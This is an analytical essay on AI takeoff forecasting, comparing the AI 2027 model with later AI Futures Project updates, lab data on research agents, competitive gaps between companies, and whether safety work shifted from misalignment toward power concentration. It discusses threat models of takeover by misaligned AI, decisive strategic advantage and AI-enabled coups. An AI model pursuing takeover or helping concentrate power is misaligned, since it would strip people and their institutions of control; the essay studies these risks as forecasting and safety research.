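In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), each would take 1.2 times as long if research taste were the only thing improving. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months under the old assumption and 13 years under the new one. The full new model predicts a much faster takeoff than the 13-year figure suggests, because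 it also includes more chips and better coding. It still gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median. Lifland himself gave a 30 percent chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance in under three.

In 2026 the forecasts for arrival and takeoff moved in different directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. A few months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates slightly closer again but lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. The team had realised that a company can't benefit from a better algorithm until it has trained a new model with it, which takes time.

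By mid-2026, the group that had done most to revive interest in fast takeoff was somewhat less confident in the idea than when it published *AI 2027*, though it still thought a takeoff of about a year was a serious possibility. The revival was therefore weaker than would be ideal for testing the prediction about priorities.

### What the measurements show

People can now argue about AI research using data from inside the laboratories. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

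| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied a lot by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

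Doubling a success rate in seven months is fast progress, but it doesn't mean research became twice as fast. If 46 percent of all research work became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, since people have to check what the agents produce, or larger if researchers use agents for experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

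Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts of a fast takeoff. Those forecasts rely heavily on tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Extending METR's results to September 2026 suggests that the best AI should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents completed at the same success rate, which implies tasks of about 12 minutes. An agent can therefore finish nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks and still be unreliable on much shorter ones.

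The gap shrinks from a ratio of 133 to 33 when Naam matches models by their general capability. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring neat tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier. But researchers choose what to give their agents, and will probably try harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Some tasks may also be impossible for anyone. Anthropic had published less data of this kind, so its models might be further ahead than OpenAI's figures suggest.

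METR itself reached a less sceptical conclusion that month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns, in the rest of its title, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Kokotajlo had worried about this a year earlier, because longer tests cost more to design and take longer for people to complete for comparison.

Small disagreements about the present can change a forecast considerably. In mid-2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months. He also estimated that a 20-fold speedup would mean coding was fully automated. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. A METR study had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought that was too low,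 and Anthropic's staff had estimated theirs at about four times. At the same doubling rate, the wait would be about 33 months starting from 1.2 and about 13 months starting from four.

### Faster research is not yet a lead

All these figures are about how fast AI improves. A decisive strategic advantage also requires one project to get far ahead, and agents that speed up research at OpenAI may do the same at Google and Anthropic.

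*AI 2027* has one leading company mainly because of when its writers began. Lifland said that OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, so they assumed it would stay ahead. Shortly before publication the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting much of the story. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have predicted one because several companies had a lot of computing power. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect any company to lead by as much as OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company.

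Chinese companies were further behind. In mid-2026 they trailed the best American models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in their update that the true gap was probably larger, since no Chinese model seemed to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into one, as it does in *AI 2027*.

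A four-month lead is not decisive at the current rate of progress, but it might become decisive in a software explosion. In Davidson's example of one, that lead is worth three years of ordinary progress. How far behind the follower falls depends on whether its own research speeds up at about the same time. If it does, the follower will reach the leader's current level four months later, which may or may not be soon enough to defend itself.

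Outsiders can't measure the gap exactly, because companies often have better models than the ones they sell. Lifland expects the difference between a company's internal and released models to be smaller when competition is close, since a company that holds back a product risks losing customers to a rival. A close race would also make it harder for one company to control everything. But he added that the government might back one company, which could then probably crush competitors whose AI was nearly as good.

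### Did work on structure and power shrink?

There is no sign that priorities moved back. The first wave of this work appeared at almost the same time as *AI 2027*. Kulveit's group published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions came out in March, and the coup report followed in April. None of these could have been a response to the scenario, so the answer depends mainly on what people did afterwards.

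They went on working on the subject. Duvenaud's workshop on civilisation after human-level AI, the index of disempowerment and the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning all date from this period. By August 2026, when Jedlička criticised the gradual accounts, there were enough of them to treat as a new class. Jedlička's paper lists four dated 2025, but that count overstates the growth. Kasirzadeh's account first appeared in 2024, and Ishizaki and Sugiyama's is really a model of AI improving itself without outside interference. Krook, also on the list, expects people to hand over more and more decisions until AI runs society.

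Opinions gathered in the previous year or so support the same conclusion. The expert panel of late 2025 ranked power centralisation among its greatest concerns, and in most of the published answers from the February 2026 summit, respondents favoured more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power.

This evidence is a poor substitute for counting grants, jobs and papers on each subject by the same method before and after April 2025, which the available estimates don't allow. So few people work on aligning institutions and economies that their number could double without changing the balance of the field much. We can therefore safely say that concern about structure and power did not retreat, but we can be less sure that its share of the work grew relative to that of misalignment.

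The best evidence comes from people who expected a fast takeoff. After *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group spent much of its effort on *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out how they think governments should act. Lifland said that while writing the first scenario they had tried to find a good ending that gave researchers more than two or three months to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics believable. So they worked out in detail what rules countries would need to agree on and what each country would try to get out of an agreement. The group also wrote about domestic regulation and changed its model, partly to estimate the effect of limits on computing power.

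Yudkowsky's position changed in a similar way. In 2008 he expected little from global politics, but in a 2025 book he and Soares called for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

All of them still considered misaligned AI the main danger. But while still expecting a fast takeoff, they were putting much of their own work into institutions, because they thought researchers would need more time than a race would allow. That contradicts the original argument's claim that institutions make little difference beforehand.

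### Could the explanation survive?

If the simple version of the explanation were right, misalignment should have become the first priority again when fast takeoff regained support, but it didn't. This is only moderate evidence against that version, because belief in a fast takeoff may not have risen much among researchers who had previously doubted it.

Someone could reply that only part of the old belief came back. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had expected one project to leave everyone else behind, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland came to expect a close race. Expecting a fast takeoff with several competitors is a good reason to worry about competition, so structural work should grow as more people expect one. This fits the writing on treaties and racing well, but it fits the concern about coups less well, since Lifland thinks a close race makes power concentration less likely. Davidson's group would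 answer that a head of state could stage a coup even if several companies had equally good AI.

The expectation of a single winner had not disappeared either. Lifland told AXRP that in a fast takeoff there may be a moment when one government or company, or a small set of them, can decide the future. There might be many AI systems afterwards, but they would all follow from that decision. This is close to Bostrom's picture, except that the winner could be a small group.

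Another possible reply is that 20 months is too short for priorities to change. Some of the structural papers of 2025 may be a late result of the doubts about fast takeoff that spread around 2018. If priorities lag beliefs by seven years, the return to misalignment should come in about 2032. But nobody specified such a delay beforehand. New entrants should also respond sooner, and Lifland thinks many people were joining AI safety because of *AI 2027*. Their choice of work would be a fair test if somebody tracked it.

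The growth of the field also makes priorities harder to judge, because a subject can expand quickly without becoming anyone's first priority. Suppose a hypothetical field grows from 300 people working on misalignment and 15 on structure to 600 and 75. The number working on structure has grown fivefold, and their share of the field has risen from 5 to 11 percent, yet five out of six new researchers chose misalignment. Someone could describe this field either as turning to structure or as still putting misalignment first.

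The summit poll partly avoids this problem because it asked where resources should be added or removed. The attendees who expected human-level AI soon were also the keenest on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. This may slightly favour the takeoff explanation, because those attendees may also have expected a faster takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, earlier arrival went with faster takeoff. Research accelerated at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17 percent of all simulations, and in about 35 percent of those in which AI surpassed human programmers in 2027.

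Kokotajlo was not sure this correlation is real. If AI takes longer to arrive, he pointed out, the world will have built far more computing power by then, so the takeoff could be extremely fast. Anyone who agreed with him would have no reason to worry less about a sudden takeover just because they expected AI to arrive later.
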